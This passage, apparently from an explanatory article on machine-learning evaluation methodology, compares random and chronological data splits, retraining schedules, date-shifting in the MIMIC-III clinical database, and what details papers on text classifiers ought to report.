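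If the court retrains the classifier every January on everything up to December, it only ever uses the classifier in the first year after training, when it scores 80. The random split's score is then 2 points too high and the chronological split's is 4 points too low. The table shows how this changes if the court retrains less often, assuming that all years are equally difficult.

| Retraining | Average score in use | Error of the random split | Error of the five-year chronological split |
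|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | 80 | +2 | −4 |
| Every two years | 79 | +3 | −3 |
| Every three years | 78 | +4 | −2 |
| Every five years | 76 | +6 | 0 |

Labelling delays matter as much as the retraining schedule. If the staff need a year to label new judgments, a classifier retrained every January is always used on judgments from the second year after its training data ends, where it scores 78. The random split then overestimates its score by 4 points.

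The example supports shorter test periods more than it supports random splits. A chronological split with a one-year test period would give the correct score of 80, and rolling evaluation would repeat that test for each of several years. The same effect appears in real data from the newspaper sections, where newer training data raised F1 by 8.4 points.

How much retraining helps also depends on which examples the experts label. Thomas and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to identify the root causes of software flaws, using a fixed number of labelled examples. When the examples came only from the most recent year, accuracy on the next year's flaws was on average 2.63 points higher than when they came from all earlier years.

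Retraining doesn't protect a model from every change. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) tests models that predict deaths and long stays using MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. In 2008 the hospital changed its record software, and with it the codes for its measurements. The code for heart rate, for example, went from 211 to 220045. Models that used the raw codes got much worse that year, and most didn't recover quickly even when retrained every year on all earlier records.

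*Rethinking clinical prediction* (2018) reports that, on MIMIC data, models matched the scores from evaluations that ignore the year only if they were continuously retrained and clinical experts had grouped the codes that stand for the same measurement. For predicting deaths, the largest drop in AUC was 0.29 with the raw codes and 0.06 with the grouped ones. In that case, a random split gave a fair estimate of the performance only of a system whose users kept both its training data and its inputs up to date.

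### Missing and altered dates

Most researchers can't run such experiments on MIMIC-III because its dates are false. To protect patients' privacy, its creators shifted each patient's dates by a different random amount, to somewhere between 2100 and 2200, as *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* explains. They kept the intervals between one patient's events, the time of day, the day of the week and the approximate season. The order of events is therefore correct within each patient's record but meaningless across patients. Sorting the records by date and cutting the list would produce what looks like a chronological split but is close to a random split by patient.

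Shifting dates in this way is common in clinical data, according to *Timing errors and temporal uncertainty in clinical databases*. Chalkidis and Søgaard left MIMIC-III out of their main experiments for this reason and gave only random-split results for it in an appendix. Others have found ways around the problem:

- Nestor and colleagues obtained special permission to see the true year of each record.
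- *Identifying and evaluating barriers for the implementation of machine learning* uses the change of software as a stand-in for time. About 50% of the patients appear only in the old system and 38.6% only in the new one, and the study leaves out the 11.4% who appear in both.
- *Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology* reconstructs approximate admission dates for the successor database, MIMIC-IV, and advises caution with one of its measures because the dates are inexact.

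A random split is the only option for a dataset with no dates, such as CaseHOLD. If the data are hospital records, a random split should still keep all of a patient's stays in the same set.

A text's recorded date can be accurate and still not show when it was first written. One of the collections that Thomas and colleagues use has more than two million scientific papers, dated by their latest update instead of their first submission. A paper submitted in 2009 and revised in 2020 would count as a text from 2020, so a split at 2015 would put old writing in the test set.

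### What to report

The details that readers need depend on the split.

| Item | Random split | Chronological split |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The collection and years that the model will label | How far ahead the score should apply, and how often users will retrain |
| Variation | The number of splits, the mean and the spread | Every boundary date with its own score |
| Related texts | The number of near-duplicates, and which texts stay together | The same, for texts on either side of the boundary |
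| Rare labels | The method of stratification, if any | The number of labels that occur only after the boundary |

With either split, the paper should state where the dates come from and publish the list of texts in each set, with their dates. Agarwal and Nenkova also recommend reporting the period that the pretraining text covers. For studies of change over time, they recommend taking the development set from the training years, because they found that one from the test year can exaggerate the benefit of newer training data.

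If the texts have reliable dates, a paper that uses a random split should also report at least one score from a chronological split with sets of the same sizes. Medicine has a precedent in TRIPOD, a reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, which favors a split by time over a random one, according to *Early prediction of mortality upon intensive care unit admission*.
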